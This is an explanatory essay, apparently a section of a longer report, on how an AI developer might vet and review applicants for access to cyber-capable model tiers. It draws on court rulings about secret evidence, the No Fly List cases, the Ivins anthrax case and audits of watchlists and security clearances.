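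In a harder case, the Czech Republic's National Security Authority revoked the security clearance of an official named Regner, deputy to the first vice-minister of defence, in 2006 (European Court of Human Rights, *Information Note on the Court's case-law 210*, 2017). The intelligence service had reported that he could no longer be trusted with secrets. The decision did not give the facts behind this conclusion (Preziosi, 2017). The undisclosed information was classified as "restricted" (Human Rights Law Centre, *Employee denied access to reasons for security clearance revocation*).

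In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), a majority of the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Regner's right to a fair trial. He had not seen the decisive evidence, but the Czech courts had. Five judges, including the European Court's president, signed a joint partial dissent.

A judge's access to the file protects the applicant only if the judge uses it. The European Court of Human Rights made this clear in a later Turkish case, *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*. The applicants were refused the security clearance they needed for a broadcasting licence. The Turkish court relied on documents that they hadn't seen even in summary, and its judgment didn't assess whether the refusal was justified.

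The EU's highest court now asks for more. In 2020, Slovakia withdrew the clearance that let a company called protectus handle secret documents. The security authority let the company comment on unclassified reports, including one about a criminal investigation, but it also relied on classified evidence. It later agreed to disclose two classified items and withheld the rest to protect its sources.

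The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *protectus* (2024) that the company must always learn the essence of the grounds. The evidence behind them can stay secret if disclosure would, for example, endanger someone's life. The national court must see everything, but that alone isn't enough. Letting a lawyer see the file isn't enough either if the authority can refuse him access without consequences and he can't discuss what he reads with his client.

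The national court doesn't have to release a document itself. If the authority withholds evidence without good reason, the judges decide the case without it. Even when the secrecy is justified, they can give the evidence less weight because nobody has been able to answer it.

A developer could give its reviewer the same powers. The reviewer would see the colleague's name and the full intake record, and could tell the adjudicator to ignore a report that staff had no good reason to hide. The reviewer could not publish the report, so the colleague would remain safe. Staff would have less reason to mark everything confidential, because they might then lose the use of the evidence. By contrast, the British panel that heard Tariq's appeal over his clearance could only advise the Home Office, even though a retired High Court judge chaired it and a special advocate took part.

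Even a powerful reviewer is of little use if the file contains only a conclusion. In a 2022 refugee case, the EU court held that an authority must make its own assessment of the facts. Mangin's *Withdrawal of refugee status* reports that the authority cannot be required to rely on a security agency's unreasoned opinion without the facts behind it. If a developer refuses an applicant only because an agency calls him "of concern", its reviewer has no facts to check.

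### Why the courts reached different answers

The courts looked partly at how much each person stood to lose. Control orders could come close to house arrest, whereas Tariq was claiming damages. Lord Hope called him "a volunteer, not a conscript" because he had chosen a job that required vetting. The judges also thought that without secret evidence the Home Office would have to give up its defence. Tariq also had some idea of the case against him, since he knew that the problem was his relatives and could describe how often he saw them.

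Regner was entitled to less than protectus because the two European courts apply different tests, not because he had less at stake. Both had lost a clearance, and an official's career is hardly less important than a company's contracts. In *Regner*, the human rights court asked whether the procedure as a whole made up for what he wasn't told, so a thorough judge could compensate for the lack of a gist. The EU court requires disclosure of at least the essence of the grounds, and nothing else can replace it. Its ruling covers only clearances for the EU's own secrets, however, because the judges held that withdrawing the Slovak national clearance was outside EU law.

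The human rights court may be moving in the same direction. In their dissent in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania*, Yudkivska, Motoc and Paczolay (2020) complained that the majority had departed from *Regner* and come closer to the view of the five dissenters in that case.

None of these rulings binds a private developer that makes its own decisions, though they are a guide to what is fair. *Tariq* is the British case most favourable to secrecy, and an access applicant, like Tariq, is certainly a volunteer. But Tariq knew roughly why he had lost his clearance, while the researcher doesn't even know that there is a report. So the ruling gives little support to a developer that tells applicants nothing.

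### Should a secret report ever decide the case?

In *AF*, the judges accepted that a hearing is unfair if the person hears only general assertions and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material. An access scheme could likewise bar any refusal that rests solely or decisively on an allegation whose gist the applicant hasn't received. The colleague's report could still decide the case while his name stays secret, because the rule applies only when the developer can't tell the researcher even the gist of the allegation.

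To test whether an undisclosed report is decisive, the adjudicator can first decide the case without it. If he would approve the applicant without the report but refuse him with it, the report is decisive. Staff can still use the report as a lead. If it prompts them to search a public forum and they find the applicant advertising exploits to anonymous buyers, they can ask him about the advertisement and rely on that evidence instead.

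Lord Hoffmann made the best case against the rule in *AF* itself. He voted with the others only because Britain had to follow the European court, and he said the court was wrong. Lawyers like to point out that even God asked Adam whether he had eaten the fruit before punishing him. Hoffmann replied that God lost nothing by asking, whereas disclosure can do the public great harm. Charges that look unanswerable do sometimes collapse when the accused replies, but he thought this was rare. If the secret evidence is overwhelming, a rigid rule frees a dangerous person to avoid a small risk of injustice. After the ruling, the government did drop several control orders because it wasn't willing to disclose enough to keep them.

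The rule has a similar drawback under the invented figures from earlier. Suppose the developer can't safely summarise one in five of the reports it receives about 10,000 applicants. Those reports concern about 10 harmless people and 0.6 dangerous ones, and if there is no other evidence, the rule stops the developer from refusing any of them. But if a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, refusing them all is the better choice under the formula.

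Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment in *AF*, partly agreed with Hoffmann. He thought good judges and advocates could have applied the old approach without much risk of unjust results. He still supported the rule, because the government needed only reasonable suspicion and a judge can't reliably tell overwhelming evidence from ordinary facts that the suspect could have explained. He also argued that people and their families resent punishment without explanation, and that the public can't be expected to take justice on trust.

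His point about low thresholds applies even more strongly to an access scheme, which might refuse someone over a 1 per cent chance of danger. Evidence that weak is never overwhelming in Hoffmann's sense, and it is the kind that a broker's contract might explain.

Undisclosable reports are probably also worse evidence than the average report. A liar has good reason to insist on secrecy that prevents a reply, and more liars would insist on it if secret reports could decide cases. If the likelihood ratio for such reports were 10 instead of 60, the chance of danger would fall to about 1 per cent, and the formula would no longer clearly favour refusal. The rule also gives staff a reason to try harder to summarise a report before declaring it impossible. In an earlier control order case, Baroness Hale observed that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than they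 first thought.

These arguments justify the rule for ordinary cyber tiers. They are weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, though such a model calls for stricter checks on everyone. If the colleague's report can't be summarised safely and nothing else supports it, the developer shouldn't refuse the researcher because of it. The developer can keep looking for evidence that he can answer, and it may have options between refusal and full access.

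## Choosing the outcome and correcting mistakes

The adjudicator can approve the researcher, refuse him, or approve him with conditions on his account, because the developer controls how people use its models.

| Outcome | What it reduces | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Access to the most dangerous abilities | The applicant may already be applying for the lowest tier |
| Named projects only | Attacks on systems whose owners haven't agreed | An exploit built for one client works on anyone with the same software |
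| Supervised use, where a second person approves sensitive requests | Misuse that the second person would recognise | That person may tire, or miss a request that looks ordinary |
| Closer logging | Repeated misuse | Staff may notice only after the first attack |
| Time limit | Harm from an approval that nobody looks at again | A dangerous member may need only a day |
| Institutional sponsor | Misuse by people nobody answers for | Shuts out independent researchers, and a sponsor may hide trouble to keep its own access |
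| Deferral while staff check the report | Decisions based on an unchecked report | Without an end date, it is a refusal without reasons |

Some of these are no use to the researcher, who has no employer to sponsor him and no lower cyber tier to drop to.

Conditions work best when they fit the allegation. The colleague says that the researcher sold an exploit. Logs would show him building another one, which is his job, but not selling it. A more useful condition would require him to tell the software's maker about every flaw the model helps him find within, say, 30 days of finding it. Staff could compare his reports with the logs. Once the maker has fixed a flaw, an exploit for it is also worth much less to a criminal.

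The value of logging also depends on how many times someone has to misuse the model to do serious harm. Suppose a dangerous member would otherwise break into 20 similar companies, one after another, but staff catch him after the second, so logging prevents nine-tenths of the harm. If he needs only one attack, on a hospital network for example, staff would catch him too late, so logging could help only by deterring him. The same is true of a model that could explain how to make a virus more dangerous, because nobody can take the answer back. For misuse of this kind, the developer needs conditions that apply before the model answers, such as supervised use.

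### The researcher's case with four outcomes

The earlier cost formula can include these options. As before, p is the chance of danger, and C and L are the harms from a false refusal and a false approval. Suppose a condition does a fraction *a* of the harm of refusal if the applicant is harmless, and leaves a fraction *b* of the harm of full approval if he is dangerous. Its expected cost is:

(1 − p) × a × C + p × b × L

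This example compares two packages, again with invented numbers. *Logged access* combines closer logging with the duty to report flaws. It burdens a harmless applicant only a little (a = 0.2) but leaves a fair amount of risk (b = 0.3). *Supervised access* limits the applicant to named projects and has a second person approve sensitive requests. This is a much heavier burden (a = 0.5) but stops nearly all the harm (b = 0.05). The table shows which outcome has the lowest expected cost.

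| What the adjudicator has | Chance of danger | L is 10 × C | L is 100 × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report, good reply | 0.7% | Full access | Logged access |
| One report, applicant not asked | 5.7% | Logged access | Supervised access |
| One report, reply fails to clear him | 21% | Supervised access | Refusal |

When approval and refusal were the only choices, refusal was better in three of these six cases. Now it is better in one.

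The result for the unanswered report at 100 times C could easily change, because supervised access is better than refusal only if it prevents at least 92 per cent of the harm. If one successful misuse is enough to cause the harm and the second person would catch it nine times in ten, supervision prevents only 90 per cent, and the developer should refuse him.

The developer should wait out the two weeks the researcher has to reply, then decide his application using the first or last row. The middle row matters only if the developer can't safely give him a gist of the allegation. In that case, the formula favours logged access at 10 times C and supervision at 100 times C. But supervision is a heavy penalty for someone who is about 94 per cent likely to be harmless and hasn't heard the allegation, and the objection to refusing him on such a report applies to supervising him too.

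The developer can still give him logged access if every independent researcher starts on those terms, because he then gets the same treatment as his peers and the conditions reveal nothing about the colleague. However, at 100 times C, the expected loss from logged access is about 1.9C, compared with 0.94C for refusal, so following the rule adds about as much loss as one extra false refusal.

An adjudicator who would hesitate to refuse someone access over a rumour may put conditions on their access without much thought. A developer should therefore treat any condition imposed because of a report as an adverse decision, and give the person reasons and a right to appeal.

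### The agent who ticked the wrong boxes

Having more outcomes to choose from also gives staff more ways to record the wrong one. The US government has a central database of known and suspected terrorists and copies names from it to several narrower lists. People on the No Fly List can't board commercial flights to, from or within the United States, while people on the Selectee List can fly after extra screening.

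In November 2004 an FBI agent in California, Kevin Kelley, filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. He meant to put her on the Selectee List and three other lists, but not the No Fly List. The instructions were to tick the lists she should *not* be on. Kelley ticked the ones he wanted her on and left the No Fly box blank, which put her on the No Fly List, according to a 2019 appeal court opinion published by the Justice Department.

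Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005 to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the list. She flew the next day and later went home to Malaysia.

The State Department revoked Ibrahim's student visa that January, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014). An official had a stack of proposed revocations containing "virtually no derogatory information" and no time to phone the FBI agent behind each one, so the department treated the opening of an investigation as enough reason to revoke a visa. She found out in March, when she tried to fly back to see a thesis adviser who was very ill.

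She filed a complaint about the watchlist. Nearly a year later, she got a letter that said the government had corrected any records that needed it, but didn't say whether hers had needed correction.

By then she had sued. Two weeks after she filed, in early 2006, an official asked for her removal from all the watchlists because she had "no nexus to terrorism", but the government didn't tell her. Its lawyers spent years arguing that she couldn't sue, and an appeal court twice revived parts of her case. The Intercept (2014) reported that in April 2013 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, tried to block the case by claiming that the information she wanted was a state secret.

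The government admitted the next month that it had listed her inadvertently. Kelley learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in September, more than eight years after he filled in the form. When the trial began in December, another government error stopped her daughter, an American citizen, from boarding a flight to testify.

The government conceded that Ibrahim had never been a threat. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered it to search every watchlist, to delete the mistaken entries or mark them as wrong in the paragraph where they appeared, and to describe under oath what it had done to each list. Correcting the central database wouldn't automatically have corrected the copies. He also ordered the government to tell her that she could apply for a waiver, which lets officials temporarily admit someone the law otherwise bars, on conditions that may include a bond.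 The consular officer who refused her a visa in 2009 had not mentioned this middle option.

Ibrahim still couldn't return. In 2009 officials had put her back in the central database under a secret exception to the usual standard, and she was still there when the appeal court wrote its opinion in 2019. Alsup let the visa refusals stand, partly because they rested on separate classified information. Kelley's mistake therefore explains only part of what happened to her, but it shows that a clerical error can go unacknowledged for years when the person affected can't see the record and nobody asks the person who made it.

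### What the courts required next

In 2010 another group of travellers sued over the No Fly List. One of them, Stephen Persaud, couldn't fly home from the Caribbean island of St Thomas, so he travelled for five days by boat and four by train to reach California for the birth of his second child, according to an *Opinion and Order* (2013) in *Latif v. Holder*. Travellers could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but its replies neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list.

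Judge Anna Brown ruled in a second *Opinion and Order* (2014) that this procedure was unconstitutional. Officials could list someone on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than likelihood, and without hearing that person's side. A traveller who didn't know the allegation couldn't correct even a simple factual error. A court could review the listing, but only on the same one-sided record. Brown told the government to design a new procedure that let travellers learn whether they were listed and why, and put their evidence on the record. The government could withhold reasons to protect national security, but only case by case and subject to a court's review.

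The government changed the procedure in 2015. It now tells complainants who have been unable to board whether they are on the list. If they ask for more, it names the criterion that applies and may summarise the evidence. They can reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then decides whether to keep them on the list. The government also told some of the plaintiffs that they were no longer on the list (seven, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

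Four American citizens stayed on the list and appealed. Three had received fairly detailed allegations. The government told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen, which is about as vague as the bad gist the cautious employee wrote for the researcher.

The appeal court ruled against all four plaintiffs. Judge Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, accepted reasonable suspicion as a standard and held that they had no right to a live hearing. But he said listed travellers should normally get all the reasons and the original evidence. The government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and if no summary or security-cleared lawyer could safely make up for the secrecy. A judge should ask what the government withheld, why, and why no less drastic measure would be enough. The court did not decide whether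 someone in another case might be entitled to a lighter restriction than a complete ban.

The ACLU (2019), which represented the four, pointed out that each had been unable to fly for more than nine years and had not been charged with a crime. It objects that the new procedure still lets the government withhold evidence in their favour. But none of the four had sent evidence with his reply, and the judges had read the classified file on the Yemen trip. The general rule on disclosure is the stronger precedent for an access scheme, since a developer will rarely hold anything comparable to military intelligence.

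Yonas Fikre sued in 2013, saying that the government had unlawfully put him on the No Fly List and stranded him abroad. It took him off the list in 2016 and asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused, because the government's promise not to relist him based on the information it then had didn't show what it would do if he behaved the same way again. The ruling was provisional, and Justice Alito added that he didn't read it as requiring the government to disclose classified information as a matter of course, as Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward* notes.

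In August 2025, another federal appeals court relied on *Fikre* to revive a former airman's claim over his past listing, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*. These rulings only concern when a lawsuit ends, but an applicant whose access is quietly restored has the same worry as Fikre. The developer should tell the applicant whether the report is still on file and whether the same conduct would count against them again.

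### The parts of a working appeal

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a way for people to appeal when they are refused access to a cyber tier. The No Fly List cases suggest which features an appeal process would need, mainly because so much went wrong without them.

The reviewer should have had no part in the refusal, and should question the source as well as read the file. In Ibrahim's time, the centre that ran the database also reviewed complaints about it. Its staff worked from existing records and didn't have to contact the agency that had nominated the person. Kelley's form looked like a valid nomination to the No Fly List, so a reviewer would have had to ask him what he had meant to discover the mistake. In the researcher's case, the reviewer should speak to the colleague again.

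The reviewer needs the whole file, including the colleague's own words and the researcher's reply, because a summary may repeat the original mistake. Even a fresh review is limited when the file is one-sided, as in an earlier case described in Brown's 2014 opinion. The TSA considered two foreign pilots a security threat and gave them 15 days to respond before a senior official reviewed the record afresh. The material they received left out the classified facts, so they could do little more than deny the accusation. A court accepted this procedure, partly because the pilots wanted American certificates only to fly abroad and so had less at stake.

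The reviewer must also be able to change the result. The head of the TSA can remove a name from the list, but first receives a recommendation from the centre that put it there. A developer could have its reviewer hear the security team's view, but let the reviewer admit an applicant without the team's consent.

An appeal also needs a deadline, and there should be a consequence for missing it. Thirty days is probably enough for one report about one applicant. If the deadline passes, the adjudicator could decide the application without the report at ordinary tiers. At the highest tiers, where that might be too dangerous, the case could go to a senior executive who has to decide within a week.

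If the report turns out to be wrong, the developer has to get other people's copies corrected too. By 2013 the American watchlist centre was sharing its data with 22 foreign governments. Alsup's order is a good model. The intake record already lists everyone who received the report, so the developer should ask each of them to confirm in writing that they have corrected their copy and warned anyone they passed it to.

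If the developer deletes every trace of the colleague's false report and another company sends the story back a year later, staff may treat it as new. The developer should keep a short note that it checked the allegation and found it false, and use the note only to recognise the story if it returns.

The intake record already gives each report an expiry date, but it is unwise to rely on busy staff to delete reports on time. Government auditors found in 2009 that the FBI had failed to remove watchlist records on time in 72 per cent of the cases that required removal. Software can delete a report on its expiry date unless an employee has recorded a reason to keep it.

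### Why applying again does not help

In April 2005 the American embassy told Ibrahim that she could apply for another visa, and that losing the first didn't necessarily make her ineligible. But after revoking the first visa, the State Department had put a warning in its database for any officer who handled her next application. When she applied in 2009, the officer refused her and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form. Outsiders can't tell how much the old warning mattered, because there was also separate classified information.

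If the developer refused the researcher because of a false report, the researcher could apply again with better references, but the next adjudicator would find the colleague's report in the same file, along with a record of the first refusal. An adjudicator who treated that refusal as further evidence would be counting the report twice. A new application can succeed on its merits only once someone has corrected or removed the report.

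## Measuring how often the vetting is wrong

The researcher can appeal a wrongful refusal, but nobody appeals an approval. The developer therefore discovers a wrongful approval only if it catches the member misusing the model or somebody traces an attack back to him. It learns even less from refusals, because a refused applicant can't show what he would have done with access. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are visible only for people who passed the vetting.

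### What a refusal rate hides

A developer can easily count its refusals, but the count is a poor measure of accuracy. In the pathogen programme, the FBI identified about one restricted person for every 234 approvals. The ratio could be that low because nearly all the applicants were honest scientists, or because dangerous people were passing when they had no record. A polygraph on its strict setting, for example, would flag very few people and miss most of the dangerous ones.

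The refusal rate also depends on whom the developer counts. *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000) reports that the Pentagon made about 399,000 favourable clearance decisions in 1998 and denied or revoked about 3,100 clearances, or 0.8 per cent. Another 14,703 cases contained disqualifying factors but ended without a decision because the person had left the department's authority. If those count as refusals, the rate is 4.3 per cent. A developer similarly has to decide whether to count applicants who give up halfway through an identity check.

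Even simple measures of vetting can be wrong. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the published data for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took, even though measuring that requires only a start date and an end date.

### The anthrax scientist

Bruce Ivins is probably the best-documented example of a possible false approval. He began work at the Army's biodefence laboratory in 1980 and became a leading US anthrax researcher. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. It adds that he worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and couldn't explain why. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

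A federal judge later authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. According to the Associated Press' *Panel*, the group concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so kept him away from anthrax, if the people vetting him had known about it. The table combines the panel's findings with the Justice Department's.

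| Warning sign | Who knew | Why it didn't reach the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric problems before the Army hired him | A psychiatrist he named on his disclosure forms | Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records |
| Continuing treatment | Ivins and his doctors | He left his history off the laboratory's annual medical forms |
| Fear in 2000 that he was having "delusional" thoughts | Two colleagues he e-mailed | He had confided in them as friends |
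| Plots of revenge involving poison, as far back as 2000 | A mental health professional | A therapist described them in court only in 2008 |
| Visible decline in his last months at work, including a black eye from a drunken fall | His co-workers | Many of them saw it and did nothing |

Ivins had signed several waivers of his medical privacy, so the investigators could have learned about his early treatment without anyone breaking a confidence. They had a name but didn't follow up. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that a psychiatrist who had treated him two decades earlier wondered at once whether he had sent the letters. The FBI had suspicions about him as early as 2004, the year the Army granted him a security clearance, but didn't question any of his mental health providers until July 2008.

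Most of these signs concern his health, which the sample grounds for a cyber tier exclude. But Ivins also admitted to prosecutors in 2008 that he had stolen a colleague's computer password and read her e-mails. That is unauthorised access to a computer system, the first of the sample grounds. If anyone had known and reported it, a developer could have refused him access for it without knowing anything about his state of mind.

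There are serious doubts about the case against Bruce Ivins. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the link between the 2001 anthrax letters and his flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, because similar mutations could have arisen independently. The Council also could not determine how much skill the attacker needed. It examined only the science and took no view on anyone's guilt.

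The panel's work has a different weakness. Its chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation, and its members were looking back at a man the government had already named as the killer, when hindsight makes odd behaviour look like a warning. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the members themselves didn't believe that a bioterrorist profile exists.

Even if Ivins was innocent and never misused his access, the vetting failed by its own rules, because investigators who had permission to collect disqualifying information didn't collect it. A developer can test for this kind of failure without learning who is dangerous.

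The same investigation also led to false suspicion of another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom many people reported to the FBI. He had worked with the same strain of anthrax, understood how an attack by post might work, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. But people in biodefence commonly wrote scenarios for such attacks as training material, and he was taking the drug for a persistent infection. The Justice Department eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask, and he later received compensation. The informants could all have been reacting to the same few facts, so the number of tips was much weaker evidence than it looked.

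### What happens after people pass

The Ivins case can't show how often vetting misses something, because investigators studied him so closely only after the letters. In a Swedish study, *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally*, Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell (2026) examined 650 people who had volunteered for military training between 2010 and 2017. All passed a basic security screening and later underwent an investigation that led to a formal decision about their access.

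In 289 of the 650 cases, the main problem already existed when the person passed the screening, and had begun about three years earlier on average. The screeners had missed it, the applicant had hidden it, or it had seemed too minor to act on. In the other 361 cases, the problem arose an average of about four years after the screening, so no check at the start could have found it. Most of the 650 cases involved crime, especially drugs and violence.

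The researchers also compared these people with others who had no such decision against them. Psychologists' ratings of the applicants' general functioning didn't predict who would get into trouble. Ratings of intelligence and suitability for command had weak and inconsistent effects. Even when combined with age and sex, the ratings explained little of the difference between the groups.

The military based its decisions on risk rather than proven harm, so not all of these cases are false approvals. The study also has the selective labels problem, because it omits anyone the screening rejected. The ratings might look more useful if those people had served too. Still, the results give a developer little reason to follow the panel's recommendation that applicants open their medical records. Many harmless people have had psychiatric treatment, and they would lose privacy if their records were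 searched.

### Ordering influenza under a pretext

Researchers can measure false approvals directly by sending in applicants whom a good screen should stop. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described such a test to a US Senate committee. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and lied about his employer. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the DNA.

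The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that the orders were placed on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, with an office as the delivery address. Twelve of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the industry's screening consortium shipped the fragments. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

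American screening guidance was voluntary for suppliers at the time, and Esvelt didn't blame them alone. A federal framework published in 2024 required buyers with federal research money to use suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

The test is strong evidence because the team knew the right answer for every order. It doesn't give a general failure rate, since every company faced the same pretext and a different pretext might have fooled more or fewer of them. It also included no orders from genuine influenza laboratories, so it couldn't measure false refusals, and a supplier that refused every order would have got a perfect score.

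### Auditing the watchlist

The best figures on bad records come from audits of the American terrorist watchlist. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General tested 105 records that the list's staff had already put through routine quality checks, and found that 38 per cent still contained errors or inconsistencies. In 35 records, identifying details didn't match between databases. Seven records had not reached all the systems that border officers and police search, and five gave the wrong instructions for handling the person.

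The auditors also tested 15 records from a special review of the No Fly List and found no errors. That is a small sample, and even if 18 per cent of the records on the list had errors, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in 20. But if 38 per cent had errors, a sample with none would be extremely rare, so the special review was probably much better than the routine checks. The auditors had noticed that some staff doing routine checks read all the supporting documents while others relied on summaries.

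That special review cut the No Fly List from 71,872 records to 34,230. The reviewers recommended moving 22,412 records to the list for extra screening and decided that another 5,086 belonged on neither list. About 7 per cent of the original records therefore did not meet the government's own criteria for any restriction on flying.

The records of people who complained were worse. Staff had closed 388 complaints by February 2007, and 45 per cent of the watchlist records involved needed changing or deleting. That figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole list, because people complain when something has happened to them, and some of the changes may have been ordinary updates.

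Poor records cause both kinds of mistake. The auditors found at least 20 records on known or suspected terrorists that front-line officers couldn't see, so the weak procedures that kept harmless people on the list also hid dangerous ones. In 43 per cent of officers' calls to check a possible match, the person turned out to be somebody else.

A later audit, in 2009, found an overall error rate of 35 per cent, according to the Charity & Security Network. Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (2014) reported that the inspector general saw considerable progress in accuracy and timeliness. Repeated outside audits probably helped, though the FBI was also changing its procedures in those years.

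Most of this work compared records with other records, which could show that a date of birth was wrong but rarely whether the person was dangerous. Rahinah Ibrahim's entry on the No Fly List could have passed such a check, because it matched the form on which Agent Kelley had mistakenly left boxes blank.

### Whether adjudicators agree

Two adjudicators who reach opposite decisions on the same file can't both be right, so disagreement reveals error even when nobody knows which decision was correct. Carney and Marshall-Mies gave 15 senior adjudicators 13 real clearance cases with the identifying details removed, and each adjudicator independently recommended granting or denying the clearance. They agreed 81 per cent of the time. In the nine cases where the official decision was available, their recommendations matched it only 62 per cent of the time.

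With two possible answers, people who guess will agree about half the time, so 62 per cent is not much better than chance. But the researchers had chosen complicated cases to bring out disagreement, and ordinary files should produce less of it. Nine cases is also a very small sample. The following year, GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001) called for more consistency in decisions about top secret clearances.

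PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security, reports that deciding cases electronically by fixed rules has made clearance decisions more consistent. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, because a bad rule produces the same mistake every time, and two human adjudicators who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

Group differences are harder to measure. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) points out that nobody collects data on race during the clearance process, although employers collect it separately when they hire. The report suggests several ways bias could enter, such as adjudicators favouring people like themselves or looking for evidence that confirms a first impression.

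A developer knows each applicant's nationality from their passport. It could compare refusal rates by country, but a difference might come from the applicants, the informants or the adjudicators. To isolate the adjudicators' part, it could give the same files to two groups of staff and hide the nationality from one of them. It should also look beyond final refusals, because an applicant who gets access after months of extra questions has still lost that time. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) examines five outcomes in US Navy clearances, including formal notices that the Navy intended to refuse someone and temporary suspensions of access.

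### What a clean year proves

A year without a known case of misuse does little to prove that a developer's vetting works. Suppose the developer has 2,000 members in its cyber tier and, as before, 1 applicant in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that every dangerous member misuses the model within the year and that staff catch half of them.

If the vetting stops no dangerous applicants at all, about 2 of the 2,000 members are dangerous and staff should catch 1 of them on average. The chance that they catch nobody is:

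(1 − 0.001 × 0.5)^2,000 ≈ 37%

If the vetting stops half of the dangerous applicants, the same calculation gives about 61 per cent. A clean year is therefore about 1.6 times as likely with this vetting as with useless vetting. That is much weaker evidence than a single informant's report, which has an assumed likelihood ratio of 60.

| Members | Chance of a clean year if vetting stops nobody dangerous | Chance if it stops half | Likelihood ratio |
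|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 88% | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 20 |

With 12,000 members, a year in which staff caught no misusers would be strong evidence that the vetting works. But such a year is unlikely, because staff should expect to catch three misusers even if the vetting stopped half of the dangerous applicants.

By a rough shortcut called the *rule of three*, something that has not happened in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For 2,000 members, that is 0.15 per cent. Since staff catch only half of the misusers, up to 0.3 per cent of members, or six people, could be dangerous. That is three times the assumed share among applicants. So on these figures, a year with no detected misuse doesn't rule out that the developer is admitting people who are more dangerous than the average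 applicant.

### Checks that a developer can run

Waiting for misuse is a slow and costly way to learn, and five other methods would tell a developer more.

One way to check for errors is to have a second adjudicator decide a sample of files without seeing the first decision. The second adjudicator needs the original documents, because mistakes in a shared summary could mislead both adjudicators. The sample should include every file with an adverse report, since two people will nearly always agree about an applicant with a valid passport and nothing against him.

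Agreement can look better than it is when refusals are rare. Suppose two adjudicators each refuse 20 of the same 200 applicants:

| | Second adjudicator approves | Second adjudicator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First adjudicator approves | 172 | 8 |
| First adjudicator refuses | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 184 files, or 92 per cent. But two people who each refused a tenth of the applicants at random would agree on 82 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

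κ = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the table, the second adjudicator refused only 60 per cent of the applicants whom the first had refused. A developer with results like these should check the 16 disputed files to find out which ground or kind of report caused the disagreements.

**Planted applications.** The developer can repeat Esvelt's experiment on its own vetting. Some volunteers apply under their real names, since forging identity documents would be illegal, but claim false employers or invented contracts. Others apply honestly, and a colleague submits a false report that the volunteer could disprove if asked. The first group tests for false approvals and the second for false refusals. Staff should know that tests happen but not which applications are tests. The developer should keep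 approved volunteers' accounts locked and plant reports only about people who have agreed to it.

If staff approve 4 of 40 planted bad applications, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent. Real attackers will also try things the testers haven't thought of. Planted applications are best for finding particular weaknesses, such as staff never phoning the employer.

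More than half of the Swedish cases began after the person had passed vetting, so checking people only at the start isn't enough. Sweden checks official records daily for people in classified posts. Most developers can't do that, but they can review the logs of a random sample of members. If staff review only accounts flagged by the software, they won't find what it misses.

Two separate reviews can also help estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Suppose the software identifies 10 rule-breakers among a group of members, and human reviewers working independently identify 8, with 4 people on both lists. The software found half of the people the reviewers found, so it probably catches about half of all rule-breakers, which suggests a total of about 20. The estimate will be too low if the same cases are obvious to both. The method also needs more examples than serious misuse is likely to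 provide, so the developer could start with more common offences, such as sharing an account.

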